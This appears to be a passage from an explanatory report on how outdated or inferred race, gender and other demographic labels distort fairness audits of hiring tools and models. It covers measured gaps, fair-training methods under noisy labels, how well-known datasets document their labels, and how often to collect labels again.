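| 500, like A | 38.9% | 50.0% | 11.1 points |
| All 1,000 | 33.3% | 50.5% | 17.2 points |

The formula applies only to the third row, where dividing the old gap of 10 points by 0.9 gives 11.1. A tester who knows only that 10 percent of B has left can narrow the gap on the new labels only to between 5.0 and 17.2 points.

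She can narrow this range by separately sampling the people the tool selected and the people it rejected. If all 1,000 had been selected, she would find that 25 percent of the selected members of B now report A and that none of the rejected members do. She could then calculate the 17.2 points. A single sample that isn't linked to the decisions would give her only the 10 percent.

Nearly all of the change in the table is in the smaller group's rate. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) reports the change in each group's rate alongside the change in the gap, and doing the same would help here. A reader who saw that B's rate fell by almost 7 points while its membership fell by a tenth would have reason to ask who had left.

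### How often changes follow outcomes

The 17.2-point case is extreme, but Saperstein and Penner found that interviewers in an American panel tended to reclassify people as White when those people were doing well. Some of that pattern may come from random error. In *How Racial Measures Affect the Estimation of Racial Inequality*, Rademakers and van Hoorn (2024) used the same panel to test how much the choice of race label changes a measured gap. They compared White people with everyone else, using four race labels for the same 6,670 people and adjusting for age, year, region and the interviewer's race.

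| Race label | Gap in income | Gap in home ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported, 1979 | 34.1% | 18.9 points |
| Self-reported, 1998 | 42.7% | 24.7 points |
| Interviewer's, 1979 | 41.9% | 24.6 points |
| Interviewer's, 1998 | 45.3% | 26.9 points |

Their explanation matches the example above. People whose income rose were more likely to be seen as White later, and the people who stayed in the non-White group were poorer on average. They found this even with fixed-effects models, the method both sides of the earlier dispute accept.

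The self-reported rows are weaker evidence because the survey offered fewer categories after 1979, which may explain some of the increase. Interviewers chose from the same three categories throughout. Random mistakes at the same rate in both years would shrink both gaps equally, so they can't explain why the gaps differ, but a higher error rate in 1979 could.

In 1998, interviewers gave a different label to 5.0 percent of the people recorded as White in 1979 and 7.9 percent of those recorded as non-White. The two groups' average incomes differed by $4,208 under the 1998 labels. If income depended only on the 1998 label, the formula would give a gap of about $3,660 under the 1979 labels, but the actual gap was $3,990. Although the incomes and percentages cover somewhat different sets of interviews, this rough comparison suggests that people whose label changed did not have the same average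 income as the rest of their new group.

There is some evidence that out-of-date labels matter less for sexual orientation. Mittleman found that accounting for changes in reported orientation made little difference to the pattern of disadvantage among sexual minorities. But that finding concerns whether the minorities were worse off, which can still be clear when the measured gap shrinks a good deal. A tester who must decide whether a ratio is above 0.8, or whether this year's tool is better than last year's, also needs to know the size of the gap.

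The same problem affects labels inferred from names and addresses. *ℓBISG* (2026) derives that the error in the measured gap equals the true gap times the total misclassification rate, with the opposite sign. This holds only if names are unrelated to outcomes among people of the same race in the same place. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reviews cases where this condition seems to fail. Inferred race made gaps look too large in some analyses of mortgage data and too small in an analysis of loan approvals that checked race against images.

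The largest study of labels linked to outcomes, *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025), is about missing labels. It used dated records of 5.3 million adult patients of American family doctors. For 73 percent of the patients, race was recorded late. The researchers reconstructed what an audit of early 2018 would have found at the time, when race was known for 59 percent of patients, and compared it with the same audit once every label had arrived.

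Patients with late labels were older and sicker and visited more often, so the early audit understated how common most conditions and tests were. For a blood-sugar test used in diabetes, its estimates were too low by 5.3 percentage points for White and Black patients and 5.6 for Hispanic patients. Because these errors were almost equal, the gaps between the three groups barely changed. In Arkansas, however, the errors did change a comparison between groups. The early audit found virtually no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than 5 points. At individual practices, 13 percent of the early estimates were off by more than 10 points.

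Estimating the missing races from names and addresses did little to correct the measured gaps. The study doesn't measure how often race changes, since under 1 percent of patients reported it more than once and the researchers kept the first report. But it shows how inaccurate a measured gap can be when the people with bad labels differ from everyone else.

### Training a fair model with wrong labels

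Developers also use group labels to train models that treat groups more equally. They usually look for the most accurate model whose gap between groups stays within a tolerance, such as 5 points. If the labels are out of date, a model can meet that tolerance for the recorded groups but exceed it for the groups people belong to now. The main methods for handling this problem date from 2019 and 2020.

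Lamy and colleagues' method is a direct use of the formula:

1. Estimate *a* and *b*, either from the data or from a sample with both old and new labels.
2. Multiply the tolerance by (1 − *a* − *b*). With the first set of error rates, 5 points becomes 4.4. For the group that kept a third of its members, it becomes 1.6.
3. Train the model in the ordinary way on the old labels, using the stricter tolerance.

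This is simple and works with many existing training methods, but it inherits the assumption that outcomes depend only on the current group.

Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied a method that adjusts a finished model by changing some of its answers at random. The probabilities of a change differ by group and are set so that qualified people have the same chance of a yes in both groups, and so do unqualified people. The developer calculates these probabilities from data in which some of the group labels are wrong.

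They proved that the adjusted model is no more biased than the original under two conditions. First, among people with the same true group and the same true outcome, label errors must be unrelated to the model's answers. Second, the two groups' error rates must add up to no more than 1. Random errors make the original model look fairer than it is, so the adjustment is too mild but still goes in the right direction. If either condition fails, the adjustment can make the bias worse, and in their counterexamples a moderate violation of the first condition was enough. The method also needs each new applicant's correct group at the moment of decision, and in some settings the law forbids a model to use that information.

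Serena Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, named ten-year-old census data as one source of wrong labels. Suppose 10 percent of a group's current members have the wrong label, and the group is the same size under the recorded and current labels. They proved that a model that meets its fairness target on the recorded groups then misses that target for the group's current members by at most 10 percentage points.

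They then proposed two ways to train against the worst case. The first needs only an upper limit on each group's label error rate, and it guards against every way the errors could fall within that limit. The second needs a small dataset in which people have both an old and a current label. The developer uses it to find what share of each old group belongs to each current group, then trains against every arrangement of individuals that fits those shares. In the example with 1,000 movers, the second method would guard against the 17.2-point case as well as the 5.0-point one. It could also handle a new category list, because the old and current labels don't need the same categories.

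Wang and colleagues tested both methods on census incomes and on Taiwanese credit-card defaults, mislabelling between 10 and 50 percent of people. Both methods kept the gaps within the target on average, while ordinary fair training missed it by more as more people were mislabelled. But both also made more wrong predictions than ordinary training, especially the method that was given only an upper limit.

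| Method | What the developer must know | What it assumes about wrongly labelled people |
|---|---|---|
| Lamy and colleagues | The sum of *a* and *b* | Their outcomes match those of their current group |
| Awasthi and colleagues | That the error rates add up to no more than 1 | Their errors are unrelated to the model's answers |
| Wang and colleagues, upper limit | The highest plausible error rate in each group | Nothing about who they are |
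| Wang and colleagues, two labels | The share of each old group in each current group | That the small dataset resembles the main one |

Developers can easily put the wrong error rate into these methods. Lamy and colleagues use the share of people recorded in a group who belong elsewhere, while the other two papers use the share of a group's current members who have the wrong record. In the invented town, only 1 percent of the small group's true members had the wrong label, but 50 percent of the people recorded in it belonged elsewhere. A guarantee like the 10-point one would not apply there either, because the recorded small group was nearly twice its true size.

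Later work mostly compares and improves such methods. Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, ran 14 methods on four datasets with errors in the labels for sex. One method that trains without group labels had equal error rates for men and women under a range of conditions, but checking this result still requires group labels.

*FairSplit* (2026) tested a training method on photographs of faces with wrong or missing labels. Ordinary training left a gap of 52.8 on the paper's scale. The method cut the gap to 28.3 when 10 percent of the labels were wrong, but did not reduce it when 30 percent were wrong. When 30 percent were deleted instead, it cut the gap to 28.0. A developer who knows which labels are doubtful may therefore do better to delete them than to train on them. This advice assumes that the people whose labels are deleted resemble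 the rest, and the late labels in Gosciak and colleagues' medical records suggest that they may not.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) adds that missing labels can change the remedy an audit recommends, as well as the gaps it measures. Some of those changes are due to noise, so the paper asks auditors to publish a baseline showing how often the recommendation would change from noise alone.

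### Why people who changed are not random errors

Researchers have tested most of these methods by switching some correct labels at random, and this is still common. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) did this with three tabular datasets, and *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) switched the recorded sex or race of 20 percent of the people in its training sample. Random switching is a reasonable way to simulate mistakes made by carelessly ticking a box, but a poor way to simulate labels that are wrong because people's group has changed.

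Suppose that three years ago an employer recorded which of its workers were under 40, when their ages were evenly spread from 20 to 64. Of those recorded as under 40, 15 percent are now 40 to 42. If the employer promotes 50 percent of people now under 40 and 40 percent of those now aged 40 and over, the actual gap is 10 points, but the gap measured with the old labels is 8.5 points.

But the wrongly labelled people are the youngest in the older group, and the employer probably treats them much like 39-year-olds. If it promotes 49 percent of them, the promotion rate for those recorded as under 40 is 49.85 percent. If the rate among everyone aged 40 and over is 40 percent, the rate among those now 43 and over must be 38.9 percent. The measured gap is then 10.9 points, which is larger than the true gap, although the formula predicted it would be smaller.

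Changes in other identities are also uneven. Teenagers who change gender move towards nonbinary more often than away from it, and multiracial Americans change the race they identify with far more often than White Americans do. Random switching at the same rate in every group would not reproduce either pattern.

An out-of-date label, unlike a random error, may have been correct when it was recorded. Quaresmini and Primiero (2023), in *Data Quality Dimensions for Fair AI*, criticise Cleanlab, a program that searches datasets for wrong labels, because it assumes that each item has one true label. If a transgender person's label changes, the program has to treat either the old or the new one as a mistake, even if each was right when it was recorded. Quaresmini and Primiero propose giving each label a period of validity, after which someone checks it, and estimating the probability that it has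 changed in the meantime. This fits out-of-date labels better than treating them as random errors does, but they leave the length of the period to each dataset and don't estimate any rates of change.

### Which label is right for which question

So far, "the true gap" has meant the gap on current labels, which is the wrong standard for many questions. If the 1,000 people who moved from B to A had always belonged to A and a clerk had misrecorded them, the tool's real gap was always 17.2 points. If they began to report A after the tool selected them, perhaps because a better job changed how they saw themselves, the gap was 10 points when the tool made its decisions. The decisions would then have caused the extra 7.2 points, and an auditor who used the new labels would mistake that increase for bias in the decisions.

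| Question | Label to use |
|---|---|
| Did the tool treat applicants equally in 2019? | The group each person belonged to when they applied |
| Did recruiters reject people because of how they looked or sounded? | The group the recruiter perceived at the time |
| Does the company pay its staff equally today? | The current group |
| Will the tool treat next year's applicants equally? | Labels collected from people like those applicants, in the same place |

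Maria, the invented employee who began living as a woman in 2019, needs two labels in such an audit. If the company wants to know how managers treated the people they saw as men and women in a 2016 promotion round, it should count her as a man. For today's promotions, it should count her as a woman. Overwriting the old label would distort the 2016 analysis, so the company should keep both labels and their dates.

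Like Hanna and colleagues, Rademakers and van Hoorn recommend using race as others see it to study discrimination. They also recommend using a label recorded before the person earned the income being studied, so that effects of income on race are not counted as effects of race on income. These recommendations conflict, because the label that best matches how people are treated now is also the one most likely to be influenced by their present status. An audit of a single decision can follow both by using perceived race recorded shortly before the decision.

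A label for how a recruiter perceived a candidate's identity is hard to recover later. An observer today can watch an old video interview but not a meeting that nobody filmed. For a tool that reads only text, the recruiter's impression may be irrelevant, and the test has to use clues to identity in the text, such as a first name or the name of a women's college.

The numerator and denominator of a rate also need the same kind of label. An imprisonment rate divides prisoners by residents, and the two counts can take their race labels from different sources. In *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith found that 17 percent of American defendants and 10 percent of prison inmates had a race in agency records that disagreed with a measure built from census data. After adjusting for this, they concluded that federal figures had substantially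 underestimated imprisonment among White, Black and American Indian people.

A fairness measurement depends on whom the labels cover as well as on whether they are current. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) estimated that 23.3 percent of White and 21.9 percent of Black members of an online platform held senior jobs. Among members who had answered a voluntary question about race, the figures were 34.6 and 33.4 percent. The racial gap was about the same in both cases (1.4 and 1.2 points), but the members who answered were much more likely to hold senior jobs. An employer that asks its staff again and hears back mainly from managers could have current labels that don't represent its workforce.

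Old records should usually keep their original labels when used to train or test a model, just as old photographs should keep their age labels. Updating only the label on Maria's 2016 record would pair her old name and résumé with her present gender, so a test on that record would be weak evidence of how the tool treats women who apply under women's names.

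## What do fairness datasets record about their labels?

To choose the right label for a question, a tester has to know who assigned a dataset's labels, when, and where. Many fairness datasets leave some of this out. The five compared here are all well known, and each is either still used in research or newly released.

FairFace contains 108,501 photographs of faces, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019, *FairFace*). Casual Conversations v2 contains 26,467 videos of 5,567 people whom Meta paid to talk to a camera (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023, *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset*). Sony's FHIBE contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people and was built to test image software for bias (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). Folktables is a software package that turns a large US government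 survey into tables for predicting income, employment and similar outcomes. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) offered it in *Retiring Adult* as a replacement for the Adult dataset. The fifth dataset, COMPAS, is a file of criminal defendants.

| Dataset | Who assigned the labels | Race and gender categories | Country | Date | Can a person withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Online workers, then a model and the researchers | Seven races, one per face; male or female | Photographs from many countries; workers' country not given | Published 2019 | No procedure described |
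| Casual Conversations v2 | The participants; annotators for skin tone and voice | No race; five genders, free text or no answer | Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the US and Vietnam | Published 2023 | Yes, at any time |
| FHIBE | The participants | 20 regions of ancestry; six pronoun categories | 81 countries and areas | Photographs from 2011 to 2024, collected from 2023 | Yes, at any time |
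| Folktables | Survey respondents; the Census Bureau filled some gaps | Nine race codes; male or female | US | 2014 to 2018, by year | No known way |
| COMPAS | Unknown | Six races, one per person | Broward County, Florida | Published 2016 | No known way |

### Who assigned the labels

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, judged the race, gender and age group of each face in FairFace. Kärkkäinen and Joo kept an answer if at least two workers agreed. If all three differed, the researchers asked three more workers, and discarded the photograph if those three also disagreed. They then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand every face on which the model and the workers differed. This catches mistakes, but it misses any error that the workers and the model share. Discarding the hardest faces probably also removed many multiracial people.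 According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, other researchers later used a program to add a label for light or dark skin, so the labels for a single face can come from quite different sources.

A race label in FairFace is the majority opinion of a few annotators who didn't know the person pictured. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of AI systems for stereotypes about health workers, uses FairFace because its groups are balanced. The phrase "Indian males" in its title can obscure the source of the labels, since it refers to faces that annotators judged to be Indian and male. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) writes "black-annotated" and "white-annotated" throughout, which makes clear that the labels come from annotators.

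Participants in Casual Conversations v2 gave their own age, gender and disability status. Meta made these answers optional and let people put some of them in their own words. Trained annotators rated skin tone and voice pitch and noted how confident they were. The voice raters heard only the audio, so they couldn't judge by the speaker's looks.

The people in FHIBE's photographs labelled almost everything themselves, but paying for self-reports gives people a reason to lie. The companies that recruited them offered more money for hard-to-find groups, such as older people, and some applicants seem to have sent in strangers' pictures. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images of 1,718 people, almost as many people as they kept. They then checked a random 400 of the remaining people, found pictures of 14 of them online, and removed those too. This suggests that pictures of about 3.5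 percent of the rest are also online, though a picture found online may still show the person who submitted it.

Folktables takes its labels from people's answers to the American Community Survey. The Census Bureau fills in some missing answers, and none of the ten columns in the standard income table shows which answers were filled in.

### What the category lists leave out

For FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the US census categories, split Asian into East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian, and added Middle Eastern. They treated Latino as a race that workers could recognise from a face. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found few photographs of either group. Most of their early photographs showed White people, so they stopped collecting photographs from the US and Europe once they had enough White faces. As a result, many people in FairFace have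 a label from an American list although their photographs come from countries that don't use it.

Meta deliberately left race out of its *Casual Conversations v2* dataset. In their plan for the dataset, Hazirbas, Bang and colleagues (2022) argue that countries define race differently, and cite the sociologist Wendy Roth's view that no single measure gives a person's "true" race. They expected skin tone, location and language to be enough for testing video and speech software. Those labels are enough to test a camera, but not to test for racial discrimination.

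Sony's researchers chose ancestry because it is more stable than racial categories that differ by country, and pronouns because people usually make them public. Ancestry rarely needs to be collected again, but it gives less information about how people are treated. Daniel, the invented man from New Orleans, could truthfully report African and European ancestry in both of his cities, but a tester couldn't learn from this whether recruiters in São Paulo see him as White.

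Xiang and colleagues found that software performed much more unequally across groups defined by both ancestry and skin tone than across groups defined by only one of them. This suggests that skin tone can't stand in for ancestry. Some of the difference is expected, however, because smaller groups produce more extreme results.

Three of the nine race codes in Folktables are for American Indians and Alaska Natives, and one covers everyone who reported more than one race. Its income table has no column for Hispanic origin, so Hispanic people are spread across the race codes and can't be identified as Hispanic unless a researcher adds that answer from the original survey.

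Researchers often shorten the lists further. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), which used Folktables to compare thousands of models, kept only the four largest race groups. This made the remaining labels more dependable, but the results don't cover American Indian and multiracial people, whose recorded race changes most often. The audit of health-worker stereotypes merged FairFace's nine age groups into three, one of which runs from 20 to 49. That group includes people on both sides of 40, the age at which US federal law begins to protect workers from age discrimination.

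### Dates and places

Folktables has the clearest dates, because every row has a survey year and a state. Unusually, researchers can get newer labels without surveying the same people again. The Census Bureau surveys a new sample every year, so researchers can download a newer year, with new people and new outcomes.

Ding and colleagues found that gaps between groups varied greatly from state to state but changed less from 2014 to 2018 than the models' accuracy did. So for American income data, the state may matter more than a difference of a few years. But data from 2020 onwards reflect the coding change that moved millions of people into "two or more races".

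The documentation of the Adult dataset gave its source only as the "1994 Census database". The Census Bureau publishes several products, so this didn't identify where the labels came from. Ding and colleagues matched Adult's columns one by one against the bureau's files and found that the source was the Current Population Survey, a voluntary survey that interviewers conduct in person or by telephone. By then, more than 300 fairness papers had used the dataset.

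Outcome labels can also go out of date. The Adult dataset records whether a person earns more than $50,000, which put someone in the top 24 percent of earners in 1994. Folktables kept this threshold so that researchers could swap one dataset for the other, but about 37 percent of people in its 2018 table earn more. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* still used the threshold in August 2026.

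Porgali and colleagues list eleven kinds of label for their videos, including the weather and the hemisphere, but not the date of recording. The omission matters little when researchers test how well a system handles the videos themselves, as *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) did, because the right label is the one that was accurate on the day of recording. It matters more to anyone who wants to know how old an answer about gender or disability is. Hazirbas and colleagues had noted that gender changes over time and that ability can too.

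FHIBE's participants labelled each photograph separately, except for ancestry, because the researchers expected most attributes to change. This is a good design for old pictures, but it relies on memory. Somebody who submitted a 2012 photograph in 2023 had to remember which pronouns applied when it was taken, and may have given their present ones. To protect privacy, the researchers published only the month and approximate time of each picture, so a user may be unable to tell whether a photograph dates from 2012 or 2022.

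### Withdrawing from a dataset

Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 other datasets used to test for bias in images of people. Only four mention consent, and the creators of seven well-known ones have withdrawn them entirely. Copies of some withdrawn datasets still circulate, so a person's picture may still be available after they leave the official version.

Participants can leave FHIBE at any time and keep their payment. Sony then tries to replace the picture with one of a person who has similar pronouns, age and ancestry. By contrast, the survey behind Folktables is compulsory, and Ding and colleagues knew of no way to revoke an answer. The FHIBE researchers spent about $308,500 on 28,703 images and another $450,000 on legal work, checking and software, or about $74 for each published image before staff time.

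Withdrawal removes a participant's whole record, which is more than is needed to fix a wrong label. A participant who said in their video that they were a woman and now identifies as nonbinary may be happy to stay in the dataset. They may also think that their old answer was right at the time and needs no correction. European data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but it is unclear whether an answer that was accurate when they gave it counts as inaccurate.

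### How researchers justify their categories

Hanna and colleagues treat race as several variables that can differ for the same person, so they wanted to know which one COMPAS contains. They concluded that nobody knows why the file uses its racial categories or how defendants were assigned to them. In 2020, Morgan Scheuerman and colleagues reviewed image databases used for facial analysis and found that few gave a source for their definitions of race and gender, and few described how annotators had assigned the labels.

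*Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) summarises a 2023 review by Amina Abdu and colleagues of how fairness papers choose racial categories. Most papers used either two groups, such as Black and White, or a list resembling the US census. They gave five kinds of reasons for their categories: the data had no others, the method needed a certain number of groups, earlier papers had used them, there was a scientific argument for them, or they mattered in the society concerned. The first two reasons are about convenience, and many papers that gave the last one assumed that readers would agree.

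Mickel tested whether the choice of groups affects results by training six models on COMPAS to predict who would reoffend. None used race as an input, but each was trained on a different set of groups. For example, one was trained on White and Black defendants, and another on White and Hispanic defendants, which a researcher could describe as "White and non-White". She then tested all six on defendants from all the groups.

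Their overall accuracy was almost the same, between 67.4 and 68.0 percent. But the share of Black defendants wrongly predicted to reoffend ranged from 34.8 to 41.6 percent, and the gap between Black and White defendants on this measure ranged from 20.7 to 25.4 percentage points.

The evidence is weaker for small groups. Mickel stresses that accuracy for "Other" defendants varied by almost three percentage points, but her percentages fit a test group of 69 people, in which case the best model would have classified only two more people correctly than the worst. The experiment also changes who is in the training data, not only what the labels are called. It still illustrates well why a label such as "non-White" is uninformative without a list of the groups it includes.

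Mickel wrote CIRCSheets, a form with 25 questions for people who create or use a dataset, to make such choices visible. The questions include who decided each person's race, whether a person could choose more than one category, and where else the data might be used. When she filled in the form for COMPAS, she found no clear answer to about half the questions. She warns that it will do little good if developers treat it as one more checklist.

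None of the 25 questions covers the date of the labels. A different form, which Ding and colleagues completed for Folktables, covers the collection period and whether people can revoke their consent. A developer who filled in both forms would cover every column of the comparison above.

### Labels copied from another file

A tester whose data has no group labels may copy them from another file, such as a voter register or an old personnel system, by matching names and birth dates. Wang warns that merging labels from outside sources, or inferring them, may introduce different kinds of error for different axes of identity. A copied label is as old as the original and reflects the same categories and collection method, even if the new column is headed only "race".

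Suppose a company copies labels from a 2016 staff file into its 2026 promotion data. The birth dates are as accurate as they were in 2016. The race column has no Middle Eastern category, and a clerk may have guessed some entries. The gender column is right for nearly everyone, but most of its errors are in the records of transgender employees. Maria, the invented employee who began living as a woman in 2019, is in the old file under her former name. If the company matches records by name, it won't find her, and she will have no label. If it matches by national insurance number, it will find her but label her as a man.

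Matching by name also misses people who have changed their surname, many of them women who married. If a company has 500 men and 500 women, and matching finds 95 percent of the men but only 80 percent of the women, the labelled data contains 475 men and 400 women. The missing women are probably more likely to be married than the women who were matched, so their promotion rate may differ.

### Labels inferred from surname and address

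Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, the method commonly used in the United States to estimate race, combines two census tables. One gives the racial make-up of everyone with a particular surname. The other gives the share of each racial group that lives in a particular neighbourhood. For each race, the method multiplies the two numbers, then scales the results so they add up to 100 percent.

The example below uses invented numbers for Lee, a man who moved into a changing neighbourhood last year. The city has three racial groups, and the neighbourhood figures come first from an old census and then from a new one.

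| Race | People named Lee | Share of the city's group living there: old census | Estimate for Lee | Share living there: new census | Estimate for Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 40% | 0.1% | 14% | 0.3% | 30% |
| Black | 20% | 1.0% | 71% | 0.4% | 20% |
| White | 40% | 0.1% | 14% | 0.5% | 50% |

With the old table, the Black estimate is 20 × 1.0 = 20 out of a total of 28, or 71 percent. With the new one, it is 20 × 0.4 = 8 out of 40, or 20 percent. The company may run the program in 2026 and date the label 2026, but the label reflects who lived in the neighbourhood at the time of the census. If the newcomers are mostly richer than the residents they replaced, the program will count many successful White applicants as Black and make the measured gap too small.

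Newer tables fix only part of the problem. Ana Garcia, the invented applicant with a Black father and a Filipino mother, took her surname from her husband, so the program will probably keep labelling her Hispanic even with recent tables. She is unlikely to know the label exists, so she can't correct it. The estimate also depends on her address, so the race in the company's file may change if she moves across the city.

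## What does it take to collect labels again?

An employer can collect labels again by sending everyone the same form a second time. It has to decide how often to do this, whether to ask everyone, what to do about people who don't reply, and whether to keep their old answers. A simple formula gives a rough interval between surveys for gender, but it doesn't work for race, because people's answers differ about as much after a few months as after ten years.

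### Choosing an interval

Suppose a share *c* of people change group each year and nobody changes back. After one year, a share 1 − c of the labels is still right, and after *t* years (1 − c)^t is. The share out of date is therefore:

1 − (1 − c)^t

If 1 percent of people change each year, 4.9 percent of the labels are out of date after five years. To choose an interval, a tester picks the largest share of wrong labels she will accept, *e*. If a share *c* of people change each year, the labels reach that limit after t = ln(1 − e) ÷ ln(1 − c) years. When both shares are small, e ÷ c is close enough.

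| Share who change each year | Out of date after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time until 5% are out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.25% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 20 years |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 5 years |
| 3% | 3% | 14.1% | 26.3% | 20 months |
| 15% | 15% | 55.6% | 80.3% | 4 months |

The top row is roughly the rate at which American adults change the gender they report, and the 3 percent row is close to the rate for Canadian secondary-school students. The bottom row is similar to the rate for Australians who called themselves bisexual. Many of them may change back, in which case the formula overstates how many labels are wrong. If 15 percent of each of two groups moved to the other every year, 42 percent of labels would be wrong after five years, compared with the formula's 56 percent.

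The formula must use the rate of change for the smallest group the tester cares about. Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, of whom 200 belong to a small group, and each year 10 people leave that group and 10 join it. Only 0.2 percent of all staff change in a year, so the formula allows about 25 years before 5 percent of the labels are wrong. By then, just over a quarter of the small group's original members would still be in it.

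It is better to base the timing on the gap the company wants to measure. In each recorded group, some share of people now belong to the other group. If outcomes depend only on a person's current group, the measured gap shrinks by a percentage equal to the sum of those two shares. For a 10-point gap to show up as at least 9 points, the shares can add up to at most 10 percent. In this company they reach 9.95 percent after two years, so it should ask again every two years.

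NORC, which runs the AmeriSpeak panel, advises long-running surveys to ask about gender identity and sexual orientation again periodically, as they already do for income and education. It gave no interval, had found no empirical work that recommended one, and was still developing its own advice. An employer can estimate its own rate of change the first time it asks again. If 2.4 percent of answers differ after three years, *c* is about 0.8 percent a year, provided the form was the same both times.

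### Why the formula fails for race

Between the 2000 and 2010 censuses, recorded race changed for 6.1 percent of Americans. At a steady rate, that would be about 0.6 percent a year, or 0.2 percent over four months. But in the Census Bureau's reinterviews, answers differed for 6 percent of people.

An employer that asked about race every January would therefore probably see about 6 percent of the answers change each time, roughly the same share as an employer that asked every ten years. Asking every year would take ten times the work and make the labels hardly more accurate.

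The employer can find out how much of the disagreement a schedule can remove by asking a few hundred people the same question twice, a few weeks apart. Hardly anyone's identity will have changed in that time, so no schedule can bring disagreement below the share who answer differently. Only the disagreement above that share belongs in the formula. That would leave nothing for ethnic group in England and Wales, and very little for disability in the United States.

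A better question can reduce the minimum disagreement between two sets of answers. Letting people tick every race that applies, and recording every choice, helps those who would otherwise have to choose between two true answers. The employer can also run its test once with each set of answers. If the gap is 8 points with one set and 9 with the other, the disagreement hardly matters for that test.

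### Four ways to ask again

An employer that uses the labels to train a model or adjust individual decisions needs a current label for each person, which it can get only by asking everyone. An employer that only wants to measure a gap can ask a random sample and use the answers to correct the totals.

Suppose a company has 9,000 people recorded in group A and 1,000 in group B, and asks 400 from each for their label again. In the B sample, 40 people now report A, so about 100 of the 1,000 have left. In the A sample, 4 people now report B, which suggests that 90 of the 9,000 have joined. The company's estimate for B is 900 + 90 = 990. But by chance the 4 could easily have been 1 or 8, and the estimated number of joiners would then be about 22 or 180. The sample from A needs to be larger, because each person in it represents more than 22 people. If the company asked 2,000 people from A and 400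 from B, it would still be asking fewer than a quarter of its staff.

To correct a gap between groups as well as a total, the company has to take separate samples of the people its tool selected and the people it rejected, because those who changed group may have had unusual outcomes.

A company can also let people edit their own labels. Andrus and Villeneuve argue that people should at least have this chance when a company collects data over a long period and uses it in varying contexts. It costs little, and someone like Maria, the invented employee who began living as a woman in 2019, wouldn't have to wait years for the next form. But the company can't tell from the edits alone how many wrong labels remain. If 10 percent of the people labeled as members of a group no longer belong to it, and three in ten of them edit their record, 7 percent of the original labels are still wrong.

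Finally, a company can collect labels only when it is about to run a test, and delete them afterwards. The labels are then fresh, and the company holds none that could leak between tests. However, it can't easily reach rejected applicants or former staff, and the people it does reach already know the outcome. An employee who has just missed a promotion may be less willing to answer than one who was promoted.

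| Method | What it gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone | A current label for each person who answers | Most intrusive |
| Ask a random sample | Corrected totals and gaps | No new labels for people outside the sample |
| Let people edit | Corrections from those who want them | Unknown number of wrong labels left |
| Ask when a test is run | Fresh labels, with nothing stored between tests | Misses people who have left |

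For most employers, it is probably best to let people edit their labels at any time and to ask a random sample about their labels every few years, to estimate how many errors remain.

### People who don't answer

Non-response can do more harm than the old labels did. Suppose a company promoted 300 of 1,000 people in group A and 40 of 200 in group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. It then asks everyone for their group again. In both groups, 80 percent of the promoted staff reply. Among staff who weren't promoted, 70 percent reply in A and 40 percent in B, perhaps because those in B don't trust the company. In the new data, the gap has vanished: 240 of 730 people in A were promoted, or 32.9 percent, and 32 of 96 in B, or 33.3 percent.

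The company can correct this if it still has the old labels. It knows that 160 people recorded in B were not promoted and that only 64 of them replied, so it counts each of those replies two and a half times. It weights the other combinations of old group and promotion outcome in the same way and recovers the rates of 30 and 20 percent. This assumes that people who did not reply have changed group at the same rate as similar people who did.

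McCullough and Villeneuve wrote *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* for Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by foundations and companies. The guidelines list, as one of the main risks of asking for consent, that groups harmed by past data collection agree less often. They recommend building trust with those groups' representatives and finding out what puts people off. That is better than weighting because it doesn't rely on a guess about people who didn't take part, but it takes much longer.

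### Keep the old label or overwrite it

*Researchers Should Understand and Adapt Race and Ethnicity Data* (2022), by the American research organisation Child Trends, shows how much can depend on which answer a researcher keeps. It uses a survey sent every six months to people aged 14 to 26 who have been in foster care. Of the 1,967 people who had answered at least twice, 329 (17 percent) changed the race or ethnicity they reported at some point. The most common pattern was a lasting change, but some people went back to their earlier answer or alternated between two.

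The researchers then tested whether the number of foster placements differed by race, first using each person's first answer, then their most common answer, then their latest. The test produces a number called F, which is larger when groups differ more than chance would suggest. F was 1.77 with the first answers, 1.90 with the most common ones and 2.43 with the latest, and only the last was statistically significant. The three results aren't very far apart, and part of the contrast comes from where the usual threshold for significance lies. Still, a researcher who had stored only the first answers would have reported no significant difference between the groups.

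The researchers also interviewed six of the young people. Those whose answer had changed often said that they had learned something new about their ancestry, sometimes from a DNA test, so their latest answer is the better informed one. But one interviewee believed that they had sometimes missed out on a job because they ticked "Black" on the application. That belief is a reason to give a different answer on the next form even if their identity hasn't changed. Child Trends recommends no single rule, because the right one depends on the study.

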